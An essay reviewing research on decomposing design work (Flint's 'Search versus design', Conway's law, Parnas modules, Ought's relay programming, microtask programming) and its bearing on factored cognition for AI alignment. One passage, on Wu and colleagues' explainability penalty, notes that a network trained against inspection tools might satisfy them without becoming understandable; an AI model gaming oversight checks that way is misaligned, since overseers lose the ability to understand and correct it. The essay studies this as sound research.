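Milovanovic, Gero and Becker (2021), in *Decomposition and Recomposition Strategies of Professional Engineering Design Teams*, observed more people and used a stricter method. They recruited 27 engineers from an American company that makes automotive safety products, all with more than 10,000 hours of design experience, and put them in nine teams of three. Each team had an hour to design a personal assistant and entertainment system for families in the year 2025. They transcribed the conversations, cut them into short segments and labelled each one by level. For example, a tablet would count as the whole system, an app on it as a subsystem, and a game within the app as a detail. A move to a lower level from one segment to the next counted as decomposition, and a move to a higher level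 counted as recomposition.

The researchers found that decomposition and recomposition both occurred at a steady rate throughout the hour. About a fifth of all transitions went down a level and about a fifth went up, and the emphasis shifted back and forth between the two over periods of five to ten minutes. The researchers had expected decomposition to be most frequent early in the hour and recomposition later, because in several theories of design, people break a problem up first and assemble the solutions afterwards.

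The balance between decomposition and recomposition is partly a result of the method. With only three levels, a team can't keep going down without coming up again, so over a long stretch neither kind of move can outnumber the other by more than about two to one. The coding could never have recorded half an hour of pure decomposition followed by half an hour of pure recomposition. The evidence for a steady rate is also weaker than it looks, because it consists of straight lines fitted to running totals. A running total can only rise, and a straight line fits it well even when the rate is changing. If a team's rate of decomposition fell steadily to a third of its initial value, a straight line would still account for about 98% of the variation in the total, which is more than the 95% and 96% that the study's fits account for.

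The study does support the claim that the teams were still moving between levels late in the hour. Milovanovic and colleagues did not relate the teams' behaviour to the quality of the designs. They caution that nine sessions are too few to establish a general trend and may reflect one company's habits. An earlier study that used the same method found that both kinds of move declined over time.

All this fits Flint's claim that designers don't finish dividing a problem before they start building. It doesn't test his loop, though. The teams talked and sketched but built nothing that could surprise them as the 403 error surprised Flint, and the researchers didn't assess whether the parts became easier to describe.

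### Programs that nobody divided

Flint describes search as construction without factorisation. A search process works by trial and error, so it does not need stories, and most of the artifacts it could find are hard to understand. He imagines someone going through every valid Python program, who would have to pass a huge number of tangled programs before reaching the first that a typical software company would accept. He presumes that well-factored networks are just as rare among all possible networks, and that even if training started from one, each step would probably lead away from it.

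Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013), two philosophers at the University of Helsinki, studied a case small enough to inspect completely. In *Evolution and Modularity*, they repeated an experiment by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in which a simulated robot called Robby collects soda cans on a ten-by-ten grid. Robby detects only what is in its own square and the four next to it. Each of these five squares is empty, holds a can or is a wall, which makes 3^5 = 243 combinations. A program for Robby lists one action for each combination, such as stepping north or picking up a can.

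A genetic algorithm finds good lists by imitating evolution. It starts with random lists and scores each one, roughly by how many cans the robot collects in 200 moves. It then pairs the best lists, joins part of one to part of the other, and occasionally changes an entry at random. After about 800 generations, the best lists began to outscore a program written by a person. They eventually reached 480 points, while the human-written program scored 440 (420 according to a companion paper, *Understanding non-modular functionality*).

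Anyone can read such a list, since each entry gives a move for a situation. A successful Robby sometimes leaves a can in its own square and moves away, which looks like a mistake. Robby has no memory, so the can acts as a marker while the robot checks the neighbouring squares for more cans and then comes back for the one it left. No particular group of entries contains this strategy. It takes slightly different forms in different situations and works only in combination with a habit of following the walls around the grid, so people can't work out how changing a single entry would affect the score. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen take understanding to be the ability to answer what-if questions of this kind, and they conclude that search can produce behaviour too interconnected for anyone to answer them unaided.

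In Flint's terms, Robby's program has 243 parts with perfect stories, and the rest is glue. The obvious story about the whole program, that Robby is good at collecting cans, is simple but accurate only on grids like those used in the search. When Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen placed a few extra walls at random, the average score collapsed.

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen claim only that search *can* produce such things. They report that the networks controlling genes and metabolism in living cells are usually modular. One possible reason comes from simulations by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005), in which evolution tended to produce modules when the goal consisted of sub-goals that varied separately. A module can then adapt to a change in its own sub-goal without disrupting the rest of the system. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen also tried changing Robby's environment in stages. Learning became faster, but the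 population often lost so much variety that it could no longer reach the best solution.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to Flint's essay on similar grounds. He quoted *Evolution of Modularity*, a summary of a chapter from Uri Alon's systems biology textbook, which describes living things as highly modular at several scales. For example, biologists can make bacteria follow a different chemical by swapping their receptor circuits. Ngo expected deep learning to produce fairly modular minds too. He also pointed out that modules help a search because it can change one without disturbing the others.

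Flint agreed, but replied that people need stories as well as modularity: "comprehensibility = modularity + stories". Chris Olah and his colleagues had found recognisable parts in networks that classify images, such as a detector for dog heads that combines detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. But it had taken them years to get as far as identifying parts that perform elementary logic.

This is a larger concession than Flint made it sound. He had written that a search process has no need to factorise, but Kashtan and Alon's simulations suggest that it sometimes does, when the problem keeps changing in separable ways. The remaining difference between search and design is that a search that happens to produce parts doesn't explain them, so somebody has to work out an explanation afterwards.

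### Whether the story does any work

In his comment on the essay, Paul Christiano put the distinction differently, asking whether an artifact works because of its story or because of its evaluation. Reasoning out why a bridge will stand gives a different basis for confidence from trying a thousand bridges and keeping the one that stood. He acknowledged that most things work for a mixture of the two reasons, since designers test and revise, and that some work because they resemble earlier successes. He also suspected that people search a great deal while designing, by trying ideas against mental models, without being aware of it. A comment on a related post, *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information*, likewise describes any design short of "a fully formed vision from God" as partly search.

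Flint allowed that design might involve hidden search. But he thought a designer's trial and error differs from a training algorithm's, because the designer usually learns from a failed test about a general kind of failure they hadn't anticipated, then revises both the code and their story about it.

Flint hadn't thought of the story as causing anything, and he asked Christiano what it would mean for an artifact to work because of its story. An air conditioner doesn't need its manual to run, and the manufacturer may well have written the manual afterwards. Flint cared that the manual accurately describes how the machine works.

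Flint's own examples suggest an answer to his question. The programmer who writes the glue in merge sort relies on the story that the merging function returns a sorted list. If that story is false, her program fails, just as Flint's debugging went wrong while he believed a false story about the 403 code. The merging function would run without any story, but the whole program works partly because the programmer believed something true about that function. The specification of an air conditioner's compressor plays the same role if engineers relied on it to design the rest of the machine, but a manual written for the finished air conditioner does not.

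Christiano thought that automating this process by having a computer search for an artifact and a story together could be as unsafe as ordinary search, because the story still wouldn't be the reason the artifact worked. Flint agreed that this approach would be inadequate, since a process that only scores pairs of artifacts and stories cannot distinguish a faithful account from a merely convincing one. He thought it would be necessary to build the artifact piece by piece, so that the story could be developed alongside it, and said he might try to formalise the argument.

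Evan Hubinger, also an alignment researcher, was more hopeful about training. He commented that a method for explaining finished networks can also help make them if its results are used as a training objective. An overseer would use inspection tools to judge whether a network meets a standard of transparency, and training would reward the network for meeting it.

Flint did not reply, but *Search versus design* discusses a similar attempt. Mike Wu and colleagues (2018) trained networks for medical diagnosis with an added penalty that favoured networks a decision tree (a branching series of simple tests) could approximate. This made the networks' outputs resemble the tree's, but did not give the networks the simple internal structure Flint had hoped for. On one task the network and the tree still disagreed in 10% to 15% of test cases, and the tree would not help anyone understand those results.

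Wu's result shows that a network can satisfy a measure of explainability without becoming much easier to understand, and a network trained against inspection tools might satisfy them in the same way. The result doesn't refute Hubinger's suggestion, because the penalty dealt only with outputs, whereas Hubinger's overseer would have tools for looking inside the network.

Christiano also thought Flint's model was too simple, because factorisation was only one of the activities involved and "design" was serving as a catch-all for something very complicated. Flint admitted that automating design might be equivalent to solving the whole problem of AI. He hoped it wasn't, since an automated designer would only have to match what machine learning can already produce. He found factorisation more mysterious than construction, and he had no account of how a designer sees where to divide a messy piece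 of construction.

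## Whether a divided product implies divided thinking

Flint noticed that Stuhlmüller and Christiano were also working on decomposition, and he wrote three short paragraphs in *Search versus design* about how their thesis might relate to his.

### The factored artifact hypothesis

Flint says the two ideas are, on the surface, quite distinct. He had taken no position on what kind of thinking would solve the problem of comprehensible design, and he had not assumed that anyone could split that thinking up. He compares the difference to that between dividing a car into assemblies and dividing the mind that is designing the car.

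People often say that software products reflect the structure of the companies that make them. Flint adds that, more broadly, an artifact's internal organisation in some way reflects that of the mind behind it. He suggests that this may point to a deeper link between factored cognition and what could be called a factored artifact hypothesis.

He never defines that hypothesis. Judging by the rest of the essay, it is roughly the claim that people can build complex things that are comprehensible in his sense. He offers no evidence for the inference from companies to minds, and he doesn't say what would follow if the connection were real. When he surveys AI safety research at the end, he lists Christiano's amplification and distillation among the attempts to rescue search, not as something related to design.

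Flint is less guarded about his own car. He says people can take it apart and understand it because its design work had to be distributed across many engineers. He is claiming that dividing the work caused the product to be divided. Supporters of factored cognition would gain more from the opposite inference, that the thinking behind cars and programs must be divisible because the products divide so neatly into parts.

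### One programmer, six modules

For small programs, a divided product doesn't imply divided thinking. Parnas estimated that a good programmer could produce his index program within a week or two, and one programmer could write it in the six-module design Parnas preferred as easily as in the five-module alternative.

A modular program shows at most that its author could attend to one part at a time, which is much less demanding than having strangers write the parts. A programmer working alone might write the storage module on Monday and the sorting module on Tuesday, when she needs only the storage module's interface. Flint values factorisation for much the same reason. Her thinking could be said to come in pieces too, and this is probably the best case for a connection. But on Tuesday she still remembers why she put the boundary where she did, and she can move it if the sorting turns out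 to be awkward, whereas a worker in Ought's tree has no earlier work to remember.

### From the organisation to the product

The saying that Flint repeats goes back to *How Do Committees Invent?* (Conway, 1968), an article in the magazine *Datamation*. Melvin Conway asks the reader to draw a system as a set of dots, one for each subsystem, with a line wherever two subsystems communicate. The reader then draws the organisation that designed it in the same way, with a dot for each design group and a line wherever two groups communicate. Two groups must have communicated to agree on any interface between their subsystems, and had nothing to negotiate if there was no interface. When every subsystem has its own group, the two drawings are therefore identical.

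Conway's examples are anecdotes. In one, a contract research organisation had eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions. It assigned five people to the COBOL compiler and three to the ALGOL one. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

Conway allows for a group that designs several subsystems. The drawing of the organisation then merges several dots from the drawing of the system into one. A lone programmer is the extreme case, because any program, whatever its structure, collapses into her single dot. Conway's argument therefore puts no limit on what one person can design, and nobody can use it to infer from a program how many people designed it.

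The merging also breaks half of Conway's argument, because two subsystems can be unconnected even though their designers communicate. Suppose that, in Parnas's preferred version, Ann writes the storage module and the module that forms the rotated lines, while Bob writes the module that alphabetises them. Bob has to talk to Ann because his module uses the rotated lines, but it has no interface with her storage module. Conway admits in a note that this half of the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation.

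The other half has a consequence for Ought. If groups that never communicate can't agree on an interface, then the work of two siblings in a question tree can fit together only in ways that someone above them has specified. A hundred people form 4,950 possible pairs, and Conway thought that restricting communication among them caused large design organisations, and then their products, to fall apart. A tree of a hundred workers has only 99 links, which limits communication, but any connection between two branches has to pass through a shared ancestor who has fifteen minutes to work.

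Anecdotes about compilers can't show how often organisations shape their products. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, looked for this effect in matched pairs of software products. The products in each pair do the same job, but one comes from a commercial firm and the other from an open-source community, which publishes its code for anyone to read and modify. The firms had small full-time teams working in one place under formal authority, while the communities had many volunteers, scattered across places and employers, with nobody formally in charge.

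Because a program is text, software can automatically list which of the program's components depend on which others. MacCormack and colleagues arranged these dependencies in a square table, called a design structure matrix, and used it to calculate how far a change in one component could spread to the rest. In every pair of products they compared, the open-source product was significantly more modular than the firm's. The difference was as large as a factor of eight, so if a change in the open-source product could affect ten components, a change in the firm's product might affect eighty.

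This is good evidence for a link, because the two products in a pair do the same job, so the job alone can't explain why they differ. It is weaker evidence about the cause. Volunteers differ from employees in their goals, their location and their obedience to a manager, and the comparison doesn't separate these. MacCormack and colleagues also mention a suggestion by Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, that open-source development needs modular code to succeed. If he is right, projects with tangled code may fail to keep their volunteers and never grow into products worth comparing, in which case the structure of the code would affect which kind of organisation can develop it.

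When two programs do the same job, it is still reasonable to guess that volunteers wrote the more modular one. But each volunteer could read the entire program and keep learning it for years, so the volunteers were never isolated in Ought's sense.

### Conversations nobody planned

In much of engineering, the product also influences the organisation. Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, studied the design of a large commercial aircraft engine, in which each component had its own team. They recorded an interface wherever one component depended on another to work properly. For example, vibration could pass from the vanes of the low-pressure turbine to its blades, so the blade designers needed to know about the vanes. They recorded an interaction wherever one team asked another directly for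 technical information during detailed design. Then they looked for mismatches, meaning interfaces that nobody discussed and discussions between teams whose components shared no known interface.

MacCormack and colleagues summarise the study by Sosa and colleagues as finding that communication tended strongly to follow the key interfaces, and that mismatches were more likely across the boundaries between systems or between parts of the organisation. Sosa and colleagues claim only an association between interfaces and communication. They believe that interfaces mostly drive conversations, but leave open the possibility that conversations sometimes create interfaces.

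Sosa and colleagues don't treat every mismatch between a product's interfaces and its teams' conversations as a failure. Some interfaces in a complex product are unknown when the project starts, and teams discover them only by working on the parts. When teams talk without a documented reason, they may have found such an interface. Sosa and colleagues report some evidence that certain mismatches help a project, while others lead to major rework and affect customers. Workers in a question tree can't have unplanned conversations with workers on sibling questions. If neither the vane worker's question nor the blade worker's mentions the vibration between the two parts, one of them has to notice it alone and report it upwards.

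Later researchers grouped such findings under the name "mirroring hypothesis". Szajnfarber, Topcu and Lifshitz-Assaf (2022), in *Towards a solver-aware systems architecting framework*, credit Colfer and Baldwin (2016) with formalising it. In their version, ties between people are more likely where the technical parts depend on each other, and systems that match in this way perform better. The hypothesis describes a tendency, with some informative exceptions.

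*Why do product and organizational architectures misalign* follows one piece of enterprise software over 60 months and 13 versions, and traces dependencies between modules for which the organisation had no corresponding tie. These became more common when the work was routine and when the engineers worked in different places. Distance makes talking harder. When the work is routine, engineers may have no need to ask what the other module will do because they already know. If so, shared knowledge can replace communication, which is encouraging for Ought, whose workers all have the same background.

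*Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis* examined 100 air-conditioning components and their supply relationships at three firms. The firms shared less information with the suppliers of loosely coupled components, provided that the architecture of those components was stable. A modular product does seem to let people work with less contact, but the finding covers only components whose designs had settled, whereas Ought's workers would have to manage with little contact from the first day.

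### What Parnas had to know

Parnas's index program is small enough to show what finding a good division involves. Given the two lines "red apple" and "green pear", the program adds their rotated versions, "apple red" and "pear green", and prints all four in alphabetical order, starting with "apple red".

In the division by processing steps, the input module packs four characters into each unit of the computer's memory. The shift module then records "apple red" as a line number and the address of the letter *a*. To compare this version with "green pear", the alphabetiser unpacks the characters at that address itself, and the output module does the same to print them.

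In the division by hidden decisions, the alphabetiser calls the shift module to get the first character of the first word of the second version. The shift module gets the character, an *a*, from the storage module and returns it. Only the storage module depends on where the *a* is in memory.

Parnas lists five decisions that somebody might later want to change:

| Decision | Modules affected when divided by steps | Modules affected when divided by decisions |
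|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | All | Storage |
| Packing four characters into a unit | All | Storage |
| Listing rotated versions by address instead of copying them out | Shift, alphabetiser, output | Shift |
| Alphabetising the whole list before printing | Alphabetiser, output | Alphabetiser |

The two divisions do equally well on the input format. One is better only on the other four rows, so whoever chose it had to suspect that those decisions might change. That takes some knowledge of how people use such programs, for instance that packing the characters wastes time on a small job and that the lines may not fit in memory on a large one. It also takes knowledge of methods, for instance that a program can sort a list gradually, as it needs each item. The task description mentions none of this. It describes some steps, and Parnas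 noted that programmers were trained to start by drawing a flowchart of them.

A worker with fifteen minutes could perhaps have found the better division for this program. Ought's imaginary worker studied computer science, and if her course covered Parnas's advice, she knows to begin by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change. But she also needs to know which decisions those are, and in a large system that knowledge comes from having built something similar or from a first attempt at the system itself.

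Parnas found what he called a design error in his own division after students had used it successfully in class projects. He had specified that the shift module list all the rotated versions of the first line before those of the second, and so on. No other module needs this order, and specifying it ruled out a program in which the shift module produces the versions already in alphabetical order, leaving the alphabetiser with nothing to do.

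Another of his projects is evidence on the other side. He and his colleagues built a translator for a small programming notation, dividing it so that each part hid a design decision from the others. They later found that the same division suited both a compiler and several kinds of interpreter, which run a program without first translating all of it. They hadn't planned this, and many of the routines could be reused with only slight changes. An early division can therefore turn out better than its designers had reason to expect.

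Hiding a decision helps here because the designer doesn't need to have made it well. The designer of the index program needs to know that the best way to store the lines is uncertain, and can isolate that choice without settling it. So a person can sensibly divide some problems before solving them, if she knows which parts she is unsure about.

### Dividing first or building first

A worker in Ought's tree has to start dividing the task before anyone has built anything, while Flint's designer factorises something he has already learned about by building. Conway described design organisations that, like Ought's workers, divide the work first. They choose a preliminary concept, form groups to suit it and delegate the work, and each delegation narrows the range of designs they can still pursue. He thought the first concept was almost never the best one. But by the time people notice this, changing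 the concept means admitting uncertainty, which makes them look bad, and reorganising the groups, which is expensive.

Conway says the turning point comes when a system approaches the limits of its first designer's comprehension. The designer can keep wrestling with it until it becomes comprehensible, or can hand out pieces and risk losing control. A manager with a deadline and a budget will push for handing out pieces. In Ought's tree, a fifteen-minute time limit creates the same pressure.

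The best reply on Ought's behalf is that a worker can use a sub-question to request a trial. In the case of the 403 error that misled Flint, the worker at the top could ask for a small program that looks up a project, and for whatever the service sends back. If the first person she asks about the error blames the login, as Flint did, she can ask somebody else to try other project IDs. She can then drop the part of her plan that dealt with logins or, if her time is up, pass on the results and ask how to proceed. Nobody in the tree has a department to defend, so changing the plan is easier than in Conway's organisations.

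This reply answers the strict form of the objection, because the scheme doesn't require a complete plan in advance. It leaves open how much of what people learn by building will reach the person who needs it. For instance, nobody had asked Flint what to do about a missing billing account, and he decided only while writing the billing code. An isolated worker might make that decision without mentioning it, or mention it in her answer to a different question. The worker above her would then have to notice that another branch depends on it and send a new question down that branch, whereas the engine teams could ask each other directly.

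Workers can reduce this risk by writing longer reports, but whoever reads them has only fifteen minutes. The loss should be small for familiar work, where the person dividing the task can guess what the trials will show. It should be larger for a new kind of engine, though it is hard to settle by argument how much larger.

### Golf with three kinds of player

All this treats the best division as a property of the problem. Szajnfarber and colleagues used simulated golf to test whether it also depends on who will solve the parts. They chose golf because each shot starts where the last one ended, just as engineering tasks often start from the output of another task, and because different shots need different skills.

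The simulated course has nine identical holes of 700 yards. A hole can stay whole, or it can be divided in one of three ways:

- the long game up to the green, then the putting
- the drive from the tee, then everything after it
- the drive, the fairway and the putting

Each part can go to one of three kinds of player. A professional is reliable at everything and works alone. Amateurs are erratic, but a hundred of them attempt the part and the simulation keeps the best result. Specialists are excellent at long drives and otherwise play like amateurs, and the best of three bidders gets the job. At each handover, the next player starts from the ball nearest the hole. Combining the divisions with the players gives 3 + 9 + 9 + 27 = 48 arrangements, and Szajnfarber and colleagues ran each one 1,000 times.

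If professionals do all the work, the best options are to leave the hole undivided or to separate only the putting. A professional who will also play the next shot can aim the drive at a spot that makes that shot easier, and this advantage disappears when somebody else takes over after the drive. For amateurs, the best division separates the drive from everything else. For specialists, dividing the hole into three is best by a small margin.

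The amateurs gain because a crowd produces one good stroke far more often than several in a row. Szajnfarber and colleagues suggest that an amateur might have a lucky stroke once in 20 attempts. If so, the chance that at least one of a hundred amateurs has a lucky stroke is 1 − (19/20)^100, or about 99%, but the chance that at least one has three in a row is 1 − (7,999/8,000)^100, or just over 1%. If somebody could pick out the best ball after every stroke, the crowd would produce three lucky strokes in a row about 98% of the time. This works only if it is easy to tell which ball is best, just as Simon's burglar could easily hear a dial click.

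More division isn't always better, even for amateurs, because the handover rule ignores how many strokes a ball has taken. The ball nearest the hole may have taken an extra stroke to get there.

Scores were lowest when a specialist drove and a hundred amateurs played the rest of the hole. This took 29% fewer strokes than a professional playing alone and also cost less. But when the hole was not divided, even a crowd of 10,000 amateurs did worse than the professional. It is also easy to divide the work badly, since about half of all the arrangements were worse than the professional on every measure (strokes, cost and how much of the work fell to professionals).

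These figures depend on invented players. When Szajnfarber and colleagues gave the amateurs' approach shots a heavily skewed distribution, no arrangement beat the professional on every measure, although they considered that version unrealistic. They also point out that nearly every attempt at golf ends with the ball in the hole, whereas many attempts at innovation produce nothing that works, so the simulation may overstate how well crowds do. They can still claim an existence proof, because the preferred division stayed the same for each kind of player in all their checks and differed between kinds.

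Part of the professionals' loss comes from a poor interface. In the simulation, every professional likes to play the second shot from the same spot, so a one-line instruction to leave the ball there would recover much of what they lose through division. Real golfers prefer different spots, so whoever writes the instruction has to know who is playing next.

A program's modules are poor evidence of how best to divide the thinking that goes into it. Parnas chose his modules for the people who would later change the program, and Flint wants parts that a human reader can understand. A worker who has fifteen minutes and knows nothing about the project might need quite different parts.

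The simulation doesn't show what those pieces would be, or that dividing a task among such workers improves the result. When a single player of one kind attempted each part once, division didn't help amateurs or specialists, and it hurt professionals when it stopped them planning ahead. The gains came from picking the best of many attempts or from matching a part to a specialist. Ought's basic scheme includes neither, because its workers are interchangeable and each answers once. Ought also divides questions because no worker has time to answer the whole, whereas every golfer in the simulation has time to finish the hole.

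## The relay programming experiment of 2018

In the autumn of 2018, Ought tested ten-minute turns with programmers. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors, had proposed the idea as a game called relay programming, in which a problem passes down a chain of people by email. Each player has ten minutes to make progress and write the message that the next player will receive.

Shlegeris's sample problem was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to give exactly five cubes. He didn't know how to solve it, but gave himself a 75% chance of doing so in five hours. He imagined that the first player might list three approaches and leave instructions at the top of the email to investigate each one, summarise how promising it is, then compare the summaries and pursue the best approach.

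Before anyone played, Rohin Shah predicted that a relay would take more than fifty times as long as one person on this problem. That would mean over 250 hours of work by 1,500 players, and he suspected that they would never finish unless the email happened to reach an expert. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, although the fifth player might solve it by ignoring the first four.

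### Four problems out of forty

Ought ran the game from September to November with 103 volunteers. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One simple problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

The first player received only the problem. Each player spent ten minutes writing notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor, then handed both to someone who hadn't seen them. The chain ended when the website accepted an answer.

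The volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. That is twelve hours per solution, including the work on problems they never finished. The average problem received only 72 minutes, enough for about seven ten-minute turns. Fifteen of the 40 chains had five players or fewer, so many stopped before a competent programmer working alone would have been sure to finish. The volunteers also averaged fewer than three turns each, and because a small group did much of the work, most had hardly any practice.

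Ought concluded only that inexperienced relay players are probably less efficient than people working normally on this kind of problem. It hadn't run a rigorous comparison with solo programmers, and it thought players might improve as they developed strategies. Ben Goldhaber, who led the experiment, later said he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software had made relay programming so hard. He didn't think the experiment showed much about factored cognition either way.

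### What ten minutes was enough for

The players' experiences are more informative than the score. One participant made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step. For example, a problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime. A player could write that check in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, because it takes a number and returns yes or no.

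At other times, the same participant opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading it could take the whole turn. This is likely to happen in any long relay, because the notes grow while each turn stays the same length. If each player adds notes that take one minute to read, the eleventh player has no time left to work on the problem.

Players responded by labelling their notes with square brackets and crossing out dead ends, so that others could see what to skip. On one problem, they spent several turns tidying the document and writing out next steps. Goldhaber came to think that anyone handing over part of a problem should first decide what the answer to that part will look like, which in Parnas's terms means specifying an interface.

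Bugs were harder to hand over. The longest chain, of 41 players, worked on Pandigital Step Numbers, a problem about counting the numbers below a certain limit that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. The program recorded which digits each number contained, but one line marked the first digit as absent, so it would presumably have rejected 9876543210, the smallest such number, for lacking a 9. The mistake was still there when the last player finished, after nearly seven hours of work. A player had to understand both the problem and the code to find it, and ten minutes was probably too short for that.

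Other chains went better. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. Another chain's answer was wrong by only a hundred-millionth, but the website rejected it.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, heard a bleaker account from a participant, who said the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating each other's work until somebody ignored the document and solved the whole problem in one turn. Supposedly this was usually the same person. If so, the solutions show what one talented programmer can do in ten minutes, much as Shah had predicted. But the account doesn't fit Prize Strings, and there were only four solutions, so "usually" can't refer to many cases.

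### How a relay differs from a question tree

Unlike a worker in a question tree, a relay player can see the original problem, all the notes and all the code. She chooses what to work on and can rewrite anything.

These differences make the result hard to apply to the thesis. A relay might fail where a tree would succeed, because a tree is designed to avoid problems like the ten-page log. But a player who sees the whole problem may simply solve it, so a relay might also handle tasks that a tree could not. Ought acknowledged that the relay is less relevant if independent subtasks turn out to be important, and decided not to continue the experiment.

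Shlegeris's list of instructions would have brought relay programming closer to factored cognition. If each player had read only the top instruction and replaced it with either a result or several smaller instructions, the chain would have worked through a question tree one workspace at a time. But each instruction would have had to make sense on its own, and the participant reported that writing such instructions wasn't always possible.

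### Writing one function at a time

Software researchers had already tried dividing programming among strangers, with much more structure than a shared document provides. In *Microtask Programming*, LaToza, Towne and colleagues describe CrowdCode, an online tool they tested in 2014. A client first specifies the main functions of a small library, including what each should do and what data types it takes and returns. The tool then hands out microtasks, such as writing part of a function, listing cases to test or writing a single test.

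Each worker edits only one function or test. If she needs something that belongs in another function, she describes it in one line, and other workers find an existing function that does it or write a new one. Workers can therefore divide the problem further after the client makes the first division.

CrowdCode also lets workers trace a bug without reading the whole program. Suppose a function fails its test because it calls another function, `add`, which returns −1 when given −1 and 2. The worker changes the returned value to 1 and runs the test again. If the test passes, she submits the task, and the tool turns her correction into a new test for `add`. The next worker can then repair `add` without knowing what the first one was doing.

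Twelve participants, each in a separate room, used the tool to program the rules of checkers. In 14.25 hours of combined work, they wrote 480 lines of code and 61 tests, but didn't finish. One participant found it easier to keep less of the program in mind, while others wanted to know more about its current state. Some participants recorded the wrong type of data in a function's description. Those writing tests for that function had no way to report the mistake, so they had to write tests that used the wrong type.

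In a later paper, also titled *Microtask Programming*, LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues tested a new version of CrowdCode with a ten-minute limit on each microtask. Fourteen developers worked in two groups, each trying to build the core of a drawing program. They completed 1,008 microtasks and produced 490 lines of code and 149 tests in 44 hours of submitted work.

Neither group finished in its five-hour session, though one came close. LaToza and colleagues had to change or add 13 lines in one program and 102 in the other to make them pass a separate set of tests. They blame the low output on handovers, because each worker first had to understand what the last one had left. Some of the lost time came from ambiguous function descriptions, which the worker writing a function and the worker writing its tests sometimes interpreted differently.

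Neither study compared the crowd with people working normally. Aghayi and LaToza made that comparison with 28 developers in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*. Fourteen worked alone with their usual tools, and the others formed two crowds of seven that used a similar microtask system. Everyone had 205 minutes to program the back end of an online shop, and the researchers checked the results for 39 behaviours, using tests the developers hadn't seen.

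| | One developer alone | Crowd of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviours, out of 39 | 5.28 | 29.5 |
| Correct behaviours per developer per hour | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Average time until a developer finished a first task | 164 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Reviewers' rating of the code, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The difference in the ratings wasn't statistically significant. The first tasks also aren't comparable in size, since a crowd member's first task contained about seven lines of code and a solo developer's contained about 51.

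Each developer in a crowd was about 25% less productive, a small loss compared with what Shah had predicted for the relay. But the short session favoured the crowds. The solo developers spent much of it setting up their tools and learning the existing code, and they finished their first task with less than an hour left. Over several weeks, this initial work would matter much less, but the crowds would still lose time to handovers. Only 54% of the code they submitted survived to the end of the session, because other workers rewrote or deleted the rest.

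The comparison also leaves out the work of dividing the program. The researchers wrote detailed descriptions of the tasks for both groups, and the crowds also received a definition of each function's inputs and outputs. Aghayi and LaToza did not measure how long this took. They report that in an industrial project, a designer and an engineer spent two weeks preparing materials for six workers, who then built a web application in four weeks. Those two weeks included the design itself, so only part of the time went to dividing the work.

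These results suggest that the ten-minute limit alone doesn't explain the relay's poor performance. People can do useful programming in turns of that length when somebody has already divided the work well and the task is fairly ordinary. The functions of an online shop are familiar, whereas solving a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding a mathematical idea. The microtask studies therefore support the weakest version of the thesis, that many useful tasks can be done this way. They provide little evidence about whether isolated workers can work out how to divide an unfamiliar problem.

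### One part that won't divide

In 2022 Wentworth argued that factored cognition would fail at the decomposition step. He presented the argument as a deliberately one-sided rant that conveyed his intuitions more than his considered view. He wrote that anyone who had worked in a company with more than a dozen people would know that humans are bad at dividing up problems.

One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but he expects that an owner who also knew the law would write a much better contract. He had seen the same thing in software, where a product designer who can program does far better than a designer and a programmer working together. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, but he thinks they still have no good general solution.

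An engineer who had worked on many design teams agreed in the comments. He wrote that a team of ten can design a better device than any one member could, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with overlapping knowledge of the whole. Sometimes the best way to fix a laser problem is to change an algorithm, or to notice that the customer's requirement isn't quite what everyone had assumed. He thought replacing the ten people with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

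Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well, as assembly lines show. But he was criticising a plan to use factored cognition as the main strategy for aligning AI, and a single subproblem that people can't divide would block that plan.

Suppose a solution requires 500 subproblems, each with an independent 99% chance of being divisible. The probability that all 500 are divisible is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. This calculation assumes that there is only one way to break up the original problem, so it makes Wentworth's argument look stronger than it is. An indivisible subproblem prevents a solution only if it is too big for one worker and no other breakdown avoids it. Workers can try many breakdowns, so Wentworth needs the stronger claim that some of these obstacles occur in every breakdown. His examples make that plausible for work that depends on two kinds of knowledge at once, but they don't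 prove it.

Another commenter objected that companies regularly achieve things no individual could. Wentworth replied that a hundred people can get more done in a month than one person because they work a hundred times as many hours. Factored cognition requires that no one take on a large piece of the work, but employees who spend years learning a product do.

### Persuasive mistakes

Wentworth also worried that a large tree could pass persuasive but incorrect arguments to the top. A worker far down the tree might ignore her question and instead argue that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is convincing, the worker above passes it on, whether or not it is correct. An enormous tree would produce many such messages, and the most persuasive would reach the top, even if everyone involved were honest and well-meaning.

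Ought's thought experiment has ten billion workers five levels down. If one in a million of them sends a message of this kind, 10,000 messages start upwards, and each must get past four workers to reach the top. About one arrives if each worker passes on one message in ten, and 625 arrive if each passes on half. The danger therefore depends heavily on how often workers forward a convincing answer to a question they didn't ask.

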